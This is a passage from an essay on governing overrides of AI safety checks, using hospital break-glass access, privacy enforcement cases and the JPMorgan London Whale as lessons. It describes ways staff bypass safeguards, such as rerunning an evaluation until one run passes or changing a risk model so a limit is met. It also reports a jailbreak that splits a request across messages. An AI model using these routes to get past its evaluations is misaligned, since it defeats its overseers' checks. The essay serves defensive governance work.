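The Porto warning may have discouraged some people, but it produced a poor record. Making the override harder would discourage more people, including some who should go ahead. In the warfarin trial, the deliberately inconvenient procedure did not separate good requests from bad ones. It stopped many risky prescriptions but also delayed drugs that four patients needed.

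The requester's effort should go into facts that the approver needs. Writing down which tests have failed takes time, but it also makes the requester look at them. Three paragraphs of legal warnings only add delay, because requesters scroll past them. A second login is worth keeping because it ties the request to a person.

A form that takes half an hour is reasonable for an exception to proceed, such as an early release. Twelve exceptions a year would take six hours of requesters' time, and each half hour is short compared with the days that the missing test would have taken. The same form is far too long for an ordinary soft block, where one line of explanation is enough. An engineer who has to complete it whenever a formatting test fails will soon paste in last week's answers, much as the Porto doctor repeated one sentence.

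Emergency fixes need a short form too, because people may be getting hurt while the engineer types. The engineer could write: "Filter blocks the phrase that produces poison recipes. Only the short tests are done. Expires Saturday at 02:00." The system can add the engineer's identity, the time, the exact change and the test results. The engineer then completes the record by the end of the next working day, while the details are fresh.

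The company also has to decide what happens if the recording system is down. *Controlled BTG* (Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman, 2020) proposes that a hospital should still grant emergency access when its software can't meet the usual conditions, and then audit that access more heavily, by hand if necessary. An AI developer can do the same for changes that make a system more restrictive, but should not do so for exceptions to proceed, since an early release can wait until the recording system is working again.

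### What belongs on the form

A request for an exception needs eight entries. In the first, the requester should name the exact test being set aside and the model version, because "safety testing" could mean one missing result or thirty.

Next, the requester should write what will happen to whom if the company waits for the check, and how going ahead would prevent it. The Porto staff chose "urgency" here, so the form should not offer that word or any other ready-made reason. If there is a safer way to get the same benefit, the requester should explain why it isn't good enough.

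The test results should come directly from the testing system, because a requester who summarises them will be tempted to leave out the bad ones. They must include failures and list any tests that haven't started. The form should also save a copy of the results as they stood at the time of the request. Otherwise, a reviewer a month later will see the finished tests and may blame the approver for missing a result that didn't yet exist, or excuse a reckless decision because the model later passed.

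People can easily promise substitute safeguards and then forget them. Ardagna, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, in *Regulating Exceptions in Healthcare using Policy Spaces*, distinguish rules that allow access *if* a condition holds from rules that allow it *only if* the condition holds. When several rules apply, a nurse who doesn't meet an "if" condition might still get in through another rule. But if an "only if" rule requires the nurse to be on duty, the system refuses access to an off-duty nurse whatever the other rules allow. Substitute safeguards should be "only if" conditions. If the exception depends on someone watching each session, a session with nobody watching should not start.

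An override's scope should be narrow enough to prevent other uses and wide enough to cover the emergency. Hospitals often require a new override for every record or device, which repeatedly interrupts a patient's treatment. Tasali and colleagues would instead let one override cover one patient until the emergency ends, partly because this leaves less to audit by hand. Similarly, an AI developer should use one request for everyone who will use a model to counter the same attack, because separate forms for each account would repeat the same text.

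The expiry should be a date and time. Tasali and colleagues argue against standard time limits in hospitals, because busy staff may forget them and suddenly lose access while treating someone. They propose that a clinician declare when the emergency is over, but did not test this in a hospital. Their argument is fair when a patient's life depends on continued access. For most AI exceptions, though, an early expiry only stops work until somebody asks again, whereas a forgotten exception can leave an untested model in use for months. Reminding both the requester and the approver a day beforehand prevents most unexpected expiries.

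Software should then enforce the scope and the expiry, because if an engineer has to copy these limits from the form into the live settings by hand, the two will eventually differ. In the design by Muslim and Grégoire, emergency approval produces a digitally signed token that contains the permitted scope and time limit, and the record system enforces both. An AI developer could build its release system so that an account works only while such a token is valid.

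The last two entries are the requester and the approver. Both should be individuals, not teams, and their names should come from the login. The approver's entry should also include the risk staff's note of what they verified and what they could not.

### An invented request, filled in badly and well

Suppose it is Wednesday morning. Since Monday, criminals have used an unknown flaw in a remote-access program to shut down the computers of 11 hospitals. A developer has a model, Heron, that can find and repair such flaws, but its safeguard tests won't finish until next Wednesday. Staff have run Heron in a contained system and repaired two of the program's nine versions, but the other seven run only on the hospitals' own equipment. The head of product therefore wants to give three outside security teams access to Heron.

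| Entry | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Check set aside | Cyber safeguards | Safeguard tests required before a limited hosted release of Heron 2.1. Six of the ten are finished. |
| Danger in waiting | Urgent. Hospitals are under attack. | Attackers are shutting down about four hospitals a day, and the tests end next Wednesday. Our staff can't run seven of the nine versions. The outside teams can, and they expect to repair them by Friday. |
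| Results so far | Looking good, no blockers | Five tests passed. One failed: testers got working attack code in 14 of 200 attempts by splitting a request across several messages. Four tests have not started, including the one on stolen accounts. |
| Substitute safeguards | Enhanced monitoring | Only 12 named people get access, each with a physical security key. One of our security staff reads every session live and can cut it off. No session runs unless someone is watching. |
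| Scope | Trusted partners | Heron 2.1, to find and repair flaws in this program. No other version, customer or use. |
| Expiry | When things calm down | Sunday at 18:00 UTC, when the system closes all 12 accounts. More time needs a new request. |
| Requester | Product team | The head of product, by name |
| Approver | Signed off by leadership | The chief safety officer, by name, Wednesday at 11:40. A risk officer confirmed the attacks with two hospitals and read the failed test, but could not confirm that Friday is realistic. |

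The entries in the bad column are too vague, even if they are all true. Hospitals really are under attack, and the partners may well be trustworthy. But the same entries would fit a release to three teams for four days or to 40,000 customers for a year, so the approver can't tell what they are approving. A reviewer also couldn't check afterwards whether the product team kept its promises, because "enhanced monitoring" could mean almost anything.

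The good entries help an approver refuse the request as well as grant it. The main reason to refuse it is the failed test. If dishonest users get attack code in 7 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, a user who makes ten attempts in an afternoon has about a 52 per cent chance of getting it at least once. An approver who relied on "five of six tests passed" would miss this risk.

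The substitute safeguards therefore have to address that weakness. The person reading each session can notice a suspicious request spread over several messages, which the model's own safeguards missed. The security keys partly make up for the missing test on stolen accounts. Neither is as good as a finished test. If the developer has too few trained staff to watch every session, the approver should reduce the number of users or refuse the request.

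The risk officer's doubt about Friday also matters because if the outside teams need two weeks, the tests will finish first and the case for an exception becomes much weaker. The approver might reasonably grant access until Thursday evening instead of Sunday, then ask how many versions the teams have repaired.

A developer could make the form even stricter by requiring a probability of harm and a cost of delay for the break-even calculation. The risk officer, not the requester, should supply both numbers, with a range for each. In a case as unusual as this one, the ranges may be so wide that the written facts are more useful than the result of the calculation.

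### Requests that go nowhere

The Porto researchers could not interpret 2,537 abandoned attempts because the system recorded that people had left but not why. An AI developer can avoid this by giving each case a number and linking any later attempt to it. If the requester withdraws, the record should include a one-line reason, such as that the test finished in time, the team found a safer way, or the requester opened the form by mistake. If several people withdraw because no approver answered, the company needs more approvers on call.

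Refused requests belong in the same record, with the approver's reason. Otherwise, a requester who is refused can send a better-worded version to another approver who doesn't know about the refusal. The second approver should see the first request and what has changed since. Often only the wording has changed, but sometimes there is a new fact, such as a failed test that now passes.

Nobody should be able to change a request once the approver has decided. The system should let people correct mistakes by adding a dated note that leaves the original visible. The people whose overrides are in the log should also be unable to edit or delete it. In the Heron case, the head of product could then add a note on Friday that the repairs were running late, but could not change Wednesday's estimate.

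Some staff will still avoid the form. At the Porto hospital, the number of overrides for which staff wrote their own reasons fell by almost 60 per cent in 2012 compared with the previous two years. Ferreira and colleagues could not tell whether staff had begun to override only when they needed to, had switched to the ready-made reasons or were getting the same information on paper or through other software. If override requests fall at an AI developer, it should therefore compare them with the models in use. If a model is running with neither a finished check nor an approved request, somebody has bypassed the check.

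## Reviewing overrides afterwards and acting on misuse

Recording an override does little good if nobody reads the record. When a Dutch celebrity was a patient at the Haga hospital in The Hague in January 2018, 197 staff opened the patient's file. By the hospital's final count, 85 of them had no work-related reason to do so. The hospital's software had logged who opened the file and when. The Dutch privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found no fault with the logs but found that the hospital had hardly ever checked them (*Toegang tot digitale patiëntdossiers door medewerkers van het HagaZiekenhuis*, 2019).

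### Seven checks in ten months

Haga's policy required staff to check one random patient file every two months. It also called for regular checks of records opened through the emergency button, the hospital's version of break-glass access. Between January and October 2018, the hospital made seven checks. One was of the celebrity's file, which stood out because so many people had opened it. Patients or employees had requested the other six, which found nothing improper. In its decision to fine the hospital, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), the regulator compared these checks with the hospital's 28,500 admissions and 52,000 emergency consultations in 2017.

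The hospital argued that checking was slow because someone had to go through the log line by line and work out whether each person listed belonged to the patient's treatment team. It roughly estimated that a full check took 16 to 24 hours, since the first three of the five steps took eight hours and made up a third to a half of the work. The hospital also said it had been too busy with the celebrity case to start its random checks. The regulator replied that a shortage of resources was no excuse.

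The regulator expects hospitals to check their logs systematically and to focus on where the risk is greatest. Checking a few random files, or checking only after a complaint, is not enough. Haga had no automatic alerts for unusually heavy access and did not search its logs for odd patterns.

Haga then proposed to review all emergency-button access every week, by hand if necessary. The regulator said this would clearly be enough for emergency access. It still wanted ordinary access checked more than six times a year, because employees can also misuse records they have permission to open.

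According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy penalties, the fine was €460,000, partly for weak login rules, and a court cut it to €350,000 in 2021. That year a second Dutch hospital, OLVG in Amsterdam, was fined €440,000. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines OLVG hospital for inadequate protection of medical records* (2021) lists inadequate checks on who had opened which records among the reasons. In both cases the regulator penalised the hospital for its own poor controls, regardless of any action against the employees who had looked at the records.

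### Recent cases in Britain and Canada

Late reviews are hard on everyone involved. Dean (2026) reports in *Investigation into NHS staff over access to teenager's records* that a hospital trust in Bristol has told the parents of Oliver McGowan, a British teenager who died in 2016, that at least five employees may have opened his records since his death. In September 2026, two nurses and a nursing student were under formal investigation, and the trust was asking former employees why they had looked. Few people can reliably explain why they opened a particular file years ago, so even those who had a good reason may sound evasive.

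The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, received more than 300 reports of unauthorised access from health organisations between January and mid-October 2026. It has prosecuted 16 healthcare workers for such offences in the past decade, according to its *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026). In November, it wrote to more than 200 health leaders, asking them to personally assure it that their safeguards work. The ICO had called improper access rare and primarily a cultural problem in *Curiosity is not an excuse* (2026), published in June.

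Nobody knows how rare inappropriate access to health and care records is. The National Data Guardian, an English official who advises on patient confidentiality, interviewed the people who handle these cases. The resulting report, *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026), found that cases often come to light only because a patient raises a concern or a colleague notices something. Some organisations have software that flags suspicious access but lack the staff to follow up the alerts.

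Hospitals in British Columbia checked for misuse much sooner. In April 2025, a driver killed 11 people at a street festival in Vancouver, and 32 people went to hospitals and other medical facilities. The health authorities quickly realised that staff might open patients' records out of curiosity, so they reminded employees about privacy, added warnings to the records of patients whose names were public, and audited who opened those records. One authority reported its first suspected breach four days after the attack. They eventually found that 36 workers had improperly viewed the records of 16 patients a total of 71 times, according to OIPC's *Privacy breaches following the Lapu Lapu Day Festival* (2026).

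A hospital that had not audited those records might have reported two or three cases, and its staff would have seemed better behaved. Raw counts of misuse are therefore a poor way to compare organisations. British Columbia's privacy commissioner concluded that the authorities had reasonable safeguards despite the 71 incidents, but recommended more automatic detection. In November 2026, OIPC's *Information and Privacy Commissioner confirms health authority updates following snooping incidents* (2026) announced that the authorities had met all nine recommendations addressed to them, including continued work on real-time alerts.

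### Finding suspicious entries in a long log

Large hospitals need a way to choose which log entries to read. At the Norwegian hospital described earlier, the log of exceptions was too long and uninformative to search for misuse. Stark and colleagues built a method for a large university medical centre that sorts accesses into plausible and questionable ones, depending on whether there seems to be a medical reason for them. They tried it on more than 60,000 real accesses. The hospital's data protection officer can then focus on the questionable group instead of reading random samples.

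The method is practical because it needs little data and doesn't require past accesses to be labeled as proper or improper, which few hospitals have done. Without those labels, however, it is hard to measure how much misuse the method missed. The researchers relied on manual checks inside the hospital and on a panel of outside experts. These checks can show whether the sorting makes sense, but a "questionable" access still isn't proof of misconduct. For example, a doctor who gives a colleague quick advice in a corridor may open a record for a medical reason that is never documented.

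A second approach is to compare employees with each other. *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) applied this approach to a log of break-glass access at the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam. The researchers divided users into groups, profiled each user and group in simple bar charts, and measured how far each person's behaviour differed from their peers'. Experts at the hospital found the charts easy to understand and useful for investigating suspicious behaviour.

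An investigator eventually has to explain a suspicion to the person concerned, so it matters that the grounds for it are easy to understand. A nurse can answer "You opened 40 records at night and your colleagues opened about five", perhaps by pointing out that the others work days, but cannot answer a bare risk score of 0.87.

However, comparing users with their peers won't reveal misuse that is common in the group. If everyone on a ward looks up famous patients, nobody stands out. Haga's staff noticed the celebrity case because far too many people had opened one file. Reviewers should therefore look for unusual activity on individual records as well as by individual users.

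### How many cases to read

Some arithmetic shows how much a random sample can reveal. Suppose 1 per cent of accesses are misuse. The chance that a random sample of *n* accesses contains no misuse at all is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, the reviewer needs

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, which means *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

So the reviewer has to check 299 accesses, or 59 if 5 per cent are misuse. Haga's policy of checking six random files a year looks very weak by this measure. If 1 per cent of files had been opened improperly, a sample of six would include at least one of them only about 6 per cent of the time.

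The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every case of misuse in the sample. A reviewer who notices only half of them needs a sample of 598. Reviewers are quite likely to miss that many when the recorded reasons are as uninformative as those at the Porto hospital.

A random sample is useful for estimating how common misuse is, but it catches few of the people responsible. If 1 per cent of 60,000 accesses were improper, there would be 600 improper accesses, and a random sample of 299 would contain about three of them. To catch the rest, a hospital needs software that flags suspicious accesses, and it then has to handle the false alarms.

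Suppose the software flags 90 per cent of improper accesses and 5 per cent of proper ones. These rates are invented. The results for 60,000 accesses would be as follows.

| | Improper | Proper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 540 | 2,970 | 3,510 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 56,430 | 56,490 |
| Total | 600 | 59,400 | 60,000 |

Only 540 of the 3,510 flags, about 15 per cent, are correct. That is still much better than chance, because 3,510 accesses picked at random would include only about 35 improper ones. But a hospital that sent a disciplinary letter to every flagged employee would mostly be accusing people whose access was proper.

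The flags become less reliable as misuse becomes rarer. If only 0.1 per cent of accesses are improper, just 54 of the same software's 3,051 flags are correct, or less than 2 per cent. Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the remaining improper accesses. At the original misuse rate of 1 per cent, perfect detection would raise the share of correct flags only from 15 to 17 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent would raise it to 48 per cent.

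### An email on the same night

A first response to improper access can be as simple as an email. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees of a large American academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system had detected each of them opening a patient's record without permission. On the night of the detection, 219 of them received an email saying that they had opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email.

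Of the 219 warned employees, 4 (2 per cent) committed another violation during the study, compared with 90 (40 per cent) of the 225 who were not warned. The unwarned group committed 326 further violations, more than a quarter of them within ten days of the first.

This is a very large difference, but there are several reasons to be careful with it. The study covers one hospital, so the effect may depend on how that hospital treats its staff. One of the three authors worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. Jiang and colleagues call the study a nonrandomised trial but also write that they selected the warned employees at random. If the selection wasn't random, the two groups may have differed from the start. The paper's description of its statistics also mentions a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which seems to be left over from a different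 study. That doesn't change the counts, but it suggests that nobody proofread the methods closely.

The most important limit is that 313 of the 326 repeat offences in the unwarned group involved the same patient as before. Many employees may have been following one person's illness, such as a relative's or a neighbour's, and the email persuaded them to stop. That is worth achieving, but it is weaker evidence that a warning makes someone respect the privacy of other patients. Only 13 repeats in the unwarned group involved a new patient, against none in the warned group, and those 13 could be the work of 13 people or of one.

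The trial also compared a warning email with no response at all. The medical centre took no disciplinary action until the study was over, so unwarned employees had no sign that anyone had noticed. Any quick response, such as a phone call from a manager, might have worked as well as the email. The trial doesn't show whether a suspension would have worked better.

For an AI developer, the useful part of the medical centre's approach is its speed. If an engineer overrides a soft block and leaves the reason blank, an automatic message that evening takes almost no effort and lets the engineer correct the record while the details are fresh. The message should ask for an explanation rather than announce a violation, because most flags may be false alarms. The medical centre could word its email more firmly because its system had found no permission for the access, and later checks confirmed that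 every case was a real breach.

### Reviewing every exception at an AI developer

An AI developer that grants a dozen exceptions to proceed in a year can review all of them instead of a sample. If a full review takes three working days, all twelve would take one person 36 working days, or about seven weeks. A company that can't spare that time is granting too many exceptions or has too few reviewers.

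Sampling is still useful for minor soft blocks, which staff may override thousands of times a year. If a reviewer reads 299 of 20,000 overrides and finds nothing wrong, the company can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent are improper. That could still mean almost 200 improper overrides, so a soft block should be harder to override if doing so improperly could cause serious harm.

The reviewer must have had no part in the override and must not report to anyone who did. As with approvers, the most independent person may not understand the test that was skipped. A safety researcher from another team will understand it, but may go easy on a colleague who could review the researcher's own override next month. The company can pair the researcher with an internal auditor, who signs the result. If the chief executive requested the override and two directors approved it, the other directors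 should handle the review.

When to review an override depends on what the review can still change. In the invented Heron case, an exception gave three outside security teams access to an untested model from Wednesday until Sunday evening, on condition that staff watched every session. If the reviewer starts on Monday, the accounts are already closed. On Thursday morning, the reviewer could compare the session log with the staff rota and find one employee listed as watching three sessions at the same time. The release software would have accepted this because every session had a name beside it. But nobody can read three conversations at once, and the company could still reduce the number of sessions that day.

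The first review should happen by the next working day and check only whether people are keeping to the override's conditions. A fuller review of the decision can follow within a week. For an emergency fix, the first review should also confirm that somebody is running the missing tests and that the fix has an expiry date.

The fuller review should judge the request by what the requester and approver knew at the time, or could easily have found out. In the Heron case, the reviewer would ask the hospitals whether the attacks were as frequent as the requester stated. The reviewer would also check that the saved test results included the failed one, and ask why staff couldn't have run the model for the hospitals. If a staff engineer had offered on Tuesday to travel to one of the hospitals and run it there, the exception may have been unnecessary, and the approver should have heard about the offer.

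### Running the missing test late

After an override, an AI developer can usually finish the test it skipped and learn whether the model would have passed. Hospitals don't have this advantage, because they can't find out what would have happened if a doctor had waited for permission.

The late test has to be the same test that the override postponed, run on the exact version that the company released and with the pass mark that applied before the override. Someone outside the product team should run the test, because customers may already be using the model and many people will want it to pass. If the model fails, the company should withdraw it at once and argue about the result afterwards.

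A series of late passes is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a developer has granted 20 exceptions and all 20 models later passed the tests they had skipped. An executive might conclude that the tests are a formality. Let *f* be the true share of such models that would fail. The chance of 20 passes in a row is (1 − *f*)^20, and it stays at 5 per cent or more as long as

*f* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

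The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 14 per cent, and the company would still have a 5 per cent chance of seeing this perfect record. To bring that upper limit down to 1 per cent, the company would need 299 passes in a row, as in the sampling example. At a dozen exceptions a year, that would take about 25 years.

Past exceptions are not equally good evidence about the next one. Earlier models were probably weaker, so their passes on delayed checks are poor evidence about the next model. A single failure on a delayed check is more informative than several passes, because it shows that the developer has already let through a model that the check would have stopped. After such a failure, the developer should review its other current exceptions without waiting for their results.

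### Good outcomes and good decisions

Most reckless acts cause no harm, yet people tend to conclude that an early release was a good decision if no harm followed. Suppose an executive approves 20 releases, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing serious harm. The chance that none of them does is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so more than a third of executives who behaved like this would have a perfect record. A company that promotes people on results might put one of them in charge of approvals.

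Reviewers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and punish a reasonable decision because it turned out badly. An approver with good safeguards and honest test results might accept a 1 per cent risk of harm to stop attacks on hospitals, and the harm might then happen. The warning signs will look obvious afterwards, but if the company punishes that approver, the next one will refuse a similar request even when refusing means people die.

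A late test has the same limitation. If Heron passes its remaining tests, the head of product was right about the model, but the approver may still have signed without reading the failed result. If Heron fails, the approver may still have weighed that possibility properly and limited access because of it.

One remedy is to have the reviewer write a verdict on the decision before seeing how it turned out. The reviewer can work from the copy of the test results saved with the request. Heron's late tests finish on the following Wednesday, so the reviewer should hand in the verdict on Tuesday. The company can then add those results and assess separately what they show about the model.

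Hiding the outcome from the reviewer won't work when it is already public. The reviewer can then compare the request with several earlier ones that rested on similar evidence and ended well. If the reviewer would have approved those, it is hard to call this one reckless. If they all look weak, the company has been lucky for some time and should correct its wider practice as well as one person's mistake.

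### Sanctions that don't push people into bypasses

Punishments can discourage honest overrides as well as dishonest ones. Suppose an engineer who uses the official override process has a 10 per cent chance of losing a $50,000 bonus because a reviewer dislikes the decision, so the average cost to the engineer is $5,000. Bypassing the check outside that process would bring a $200,000 penalty, but the company detects only 1 per cent of bypasses, so the average cost is $2,000. An engineer who thought only about money would bypass the check.

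Doubling the penalty to $400,000 raises the average cost of a bypass to $4,000, which still isn't enough to deter it. Keeping the original penalty but detecting 20 per cent of bypasses raises the average to $40,000. If the company also removes the penalty for honest overrides, engineers who take the official route face only some paperwork. Real engineers don't calculate like this, and most care about safety for its own sake, but the example shows why a company should improve detection before it makes punishments harsher.

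Some evidence supports this view. Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019), in *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, surveyed 303 employees of a Taiwanese medical centre. Those who thought punishment was more certain, or more severe, were more likely to say they intended to follow the privacy rules. Kuo and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of many studies, which found that certainty of punishment mattered more than severity, especially for offences such as fraud and breaking regulations.

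The survey is weak evidence because it measured what people intended to do, and staff may not admit to their employer's researchers that they plan to break a rule. Also, one of the two items meant to measure the severity of punishment was whether the hospital disciplines people who break the rules, which is closer to measuring how certain punishment is. The British figures at least suggest how uncertain prosecution, the harshest penalty, is. There were 16 prosecutions in ten years and more than 300 reports in less than ten months. The overall chance of some penalty is higher, because employers can punish staff without a prosecution.

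In British Columbia, all the employees caught looking at the festival victims' records faced discipline. Penalties ranged from letters setting out the employer's expectations to dismissal, and most cases ended in suspension. Varying the penalty makes sense because misuse can mean looking up a neighbour once or passing records to a newspaper. The National Data Guardian also found that improper access takes different forms and concluded that a single response is unlikely to suit them all.

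An AI developer could set its responses in advance, according to what people did and whether they were honest about it.

| What the reviewer finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A careful, honest override that ended badly | No penalty; the company repairs the check or the procedure |
| An honest override with weak reasoning | Training for the requester and the approver; the approver loses the role if it keeps happening |
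| A late or incomplete record | A message the same day; a formal warning if it becomes a habit |
| A broken condition or a bypass that the person reported promptly | A formal warning, and a check on whether the official route was too slow |
| A bypass that the person concealed | Suspension or dismissal, even if no harm followed |
| A false statement or hidden test result in a request | Suspension or dismissal |

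Someone who bypasses a safety check and conceals it deserves a severe response even if the model turns out to be harmless, because they denied everyone else the chance to weigh the risk. The response should be lighter for someone who reports a bypass promptly, since the company can still limit the damage. If the company treated both cases the same, engineers who made a mistake would have good reason to hide it.

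Managers need to face the same rules. If a head of product tells an engineer to register a new model as a minor update, both took part in the bypass, but the manager had more power to prevent it. The National Data Guardian warns against treating misuse as the work of a few "bad apples", because culture and technical design also contribute. If ten engineers bypass the same check in a month, a slow check or pressure to ship is a more likely cause than ten careless engineers.

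The reviewer should establish the facts and leave the penalty to someone else, because people will speak less freely to a reviewer who can dismiss them. The National Data Guardian found that the staff who protect information and the staff who handle employment matters often have different priorities in these cases. An AI developer can avoid some of that conflict by having both groups agree on the table of responses before the first case. The accused person should see the evidence and be able to reply before anyone decides, particularly when the case began with an automatic flag.

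Dismissal also protects less in AI development than in medicine. British Columbia's commissioner wants employers to be required to tell a health worker's professional college about any privacy violation that leads to suspension or dismissal, as they already are in Ontario. The college can then notice a pattern across several employers. AI engineers have no such college, so a researcher fired for hiding a failed test could be running evaluations at another company a month later, unless the new employer asks why the researcher left and gets an honest answer.

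Staff will judge the override system by what happened to their colleagues. After each review, the developer can circulate a short account with the names removed, even when it found nothing wrong. An engineer who has read about several colleagues who overrode a check in good faith and kept their bonuses is more likely to use the override form in an emergency.

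## Stopping exceptions from becoming the rule

A company can approve, record and review its exceptions properly and still end up with a check that stops nothing. This happens when staff keep extending an exception or change the check so that nobody needs one. In January 2012, managers at JPMorgan Chase raised a risk limit for a week and then adopted a new way of measuring risk that made the old limit easy to meet. The limit should have restrained a group of traders who went on to lose at least $6.2 billion.

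### JPMorgan's London Whale

The traders worked in London for JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of the bank's spare deposits. They traded credit derivatives, which work like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. Their trades were large enough to move the market, and the press called whoever was behind them the "London Whale". *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs the losses from emails, recorded phone calls and interviews.

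One of the bank's main limits was on value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose in a day on all but the worst 5 per cent of days. The limit was $95 million for the investment office and $125 million for the whole bank. On 16 January 2012 the traders' purchases pushed both the office and the bank over their limits, and the bank stayed over its limit for four days.

Irvin Goldman, the office's chief risk officer, asked two subordinates what had caused the breach and how and when they would resolve it. One replied that a new risk model in the late stages of approval would lower the office's value at risk. Goldman then told the bank's chief risk officer, John Hogan, that this model was the most important remedy and should cut the figure by 44 per cent. Goldman also mentioned daily trades to offset the risk, but the investigators found no significant step to reduce the figure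 apart from the new model.

On 23 January, risk staff asked to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. Hogan and Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, each replied "I approve". Dimon later told the investigators that he could normally make such a decision in "seconds", relying on his risk staff. Ina Drew, the head of the investment office, raised that office's limit to $105 million, and by 27 January the traders had exceeded that too.

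The bank approved the new model on 30 January, the day before the temporary limit expired. For the same positions on 27 January, the office's value at risk was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one.

The bank left the office's permanent limit at $95 million. If a new model reports half as much risk, a $95 million limit allows positions that the old model would have put at $190 million. Staff had recommended cutting the limit to $70 million, which would still have allowed about $140 million as measured by the old model. When investigators asked Drew why the limit had not been cut, Drew answered that "everything can't happen at once". By 6 April, the new model put the office's value at risk at $68 million, which was within the limit, while the old model would have put it at $192 million.

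There was an honest case for changing the model, since the office's analysts thought the old one overstated the risk. JPMorgan told the investigators that it had not made the change to give traders more room. But Dimon was told of the breach and promised, in the same email, that the new model would end it, and the bank has admitted that the approval was hurried. JPMorgan would normally run a new model beside the old one for several months and study the differences, but this time it did little testing. Its reviewers found mathematical and operational problems and asked for plans to fix them, which nobody completed. Even Patrick Hagan, who developed the model, was surprised to learn that it had halved the risk figure. In May the bank found that the model relied on error-prone manual data entry and contained calculation errors, and went back to the old one.

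The traders also broke a limit on how much they could lose from a very small change in the price of credit protection. They exceeded it by 100 per cent in January and by more than 1,000 per cent in mid-April. Risk staff suggested raising the limit from $5 million to as much as $30 million. The bank neither granted the increase nor made the traders sell anything, and in May it retired the limit as no longer valid. Leaving a limit unenforced is worse than granting a formal exception, because nobody has to give a reason, accept responsibility or set an end date.

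Another risk measure projected in February that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and office staff dismissed the figure as "garbage". The actual loss was very close to it, although a projection that close is partly luck. In all, the office exceeded its risk limits and loss-warning levels more than 330 times between January and April, or almost three times a day.

JPMorgan sent reports of these breaches to its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), as they happened. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no evidence that the OCC analysed them or asked what trading had caused them. The bank also notified the OCC of the new model, and the OCC did not ask how the office had halved its risk overnight. JPMorgan deserves much of the blame, because it left data out of other reports and told the OCC it would shrink the portfolio, which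 it then tripled. But the breach reports alone should have led the OCC to contact the bank.

### What an override rate can show

The JPMorgan breaches were so frequent that even someone who knew nothing about credit derivatives could have seen that something was wrong. An AI developer can get a similar warning from its override rate, the share of applicable checks that people override.

Banks use statistical models to score borrowers and measure risk, but staff sometimes set a model's result aside and use their own judgement. In their 2011 guidance on models, American bank regulators wrote that a high rate of such overrides is often a sign that the model needs revision.

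Three agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) does not mention overrides in its section on monitoring, though it recommends documentation that helps a bank track exceptions. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew a 1997 guide for examining credit-scoring models.

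The new guidance lets a bank with an urgent business need use a model before its validation is finished. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. An AI developer that overrides a safety check would need similar substitute safeguards. AI developers can borrow from the guidance, but it doesn't bind them, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. Even for banks, the Federal Reserve will not criticise a departure from the guidance alone.

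A high override rate often means either that the test flags harmless updates or that staff dismiss valid warnings, and the two problems need different remedies. Suppose a developer runs an automatic safety test on 200 minor updates in a year, 20 fail, and staff override 18 of the failures. If a reviewer finds that 17 of those 18 updates were harmless, the test is badly set and the developer should repair it, but if six were dangerous, the test works and the developer should look at the staff who keep overriding it. The Norwegian hospital where staff opened about half the patient records through an exception probably had the first problem, since its ordinary access rules didn't match the way people worked.

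In this example, staff overrode the test for only 9 per cent of all updates, because most updates passed. But they overrode 90 per cent of the failures, so the test stopped almost no updates. A company should track both figures.

A low override rate can be misleading. JPMorgan's office had no recorded breaches of its value-at-risk limit between the new model's arrival and May, while its real risk grew. Anyone who looked only at breaches would have concluded that the traders had become more careful. The company should therefore show the date of every change to a check on the same chart as its override rate. If overrides fall sharply in the week after someone changed the pass mark, the change is a more likely cause than better models.

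### Repeating a test until it passes

Staff can also get past a check by trying again, without overriding or changing it. Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl studied this behaviour at a European bank in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020). The bank's software scored each application from facts such as the customer's income. Loan officers could not overrule the score, but they entered the facts, and the bank rewarded them for loan volume.

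The bank's officers could no longer decide whether to approve a loan, but they still had discretion over the data in the application. When an application failed, they often changed some entries and resubmitted it, sometimes several times. Some changes were probably honest corrections, since a customer may forget to mention a savings account at first. But loans that had needed more attempts were also more likely to default, which suggests that many of the changes made customers look safer than they were.

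An AI team can do the same with an evaluation. Results vary from run to run, and the team can choose the settings, the prompts and the version of the model. Say a model is too dangerous to release, but has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one run by luck. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 per cent in three runs, and 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent in ten.

A team that repeats a safety test ten times and submits the best result will nearly always get approval. Nobody has to lie, since the team can usually think of a reason why each failed run was unrepresentative. The company can prevent this by setting the number of runs in advance and sending the approver all the results.

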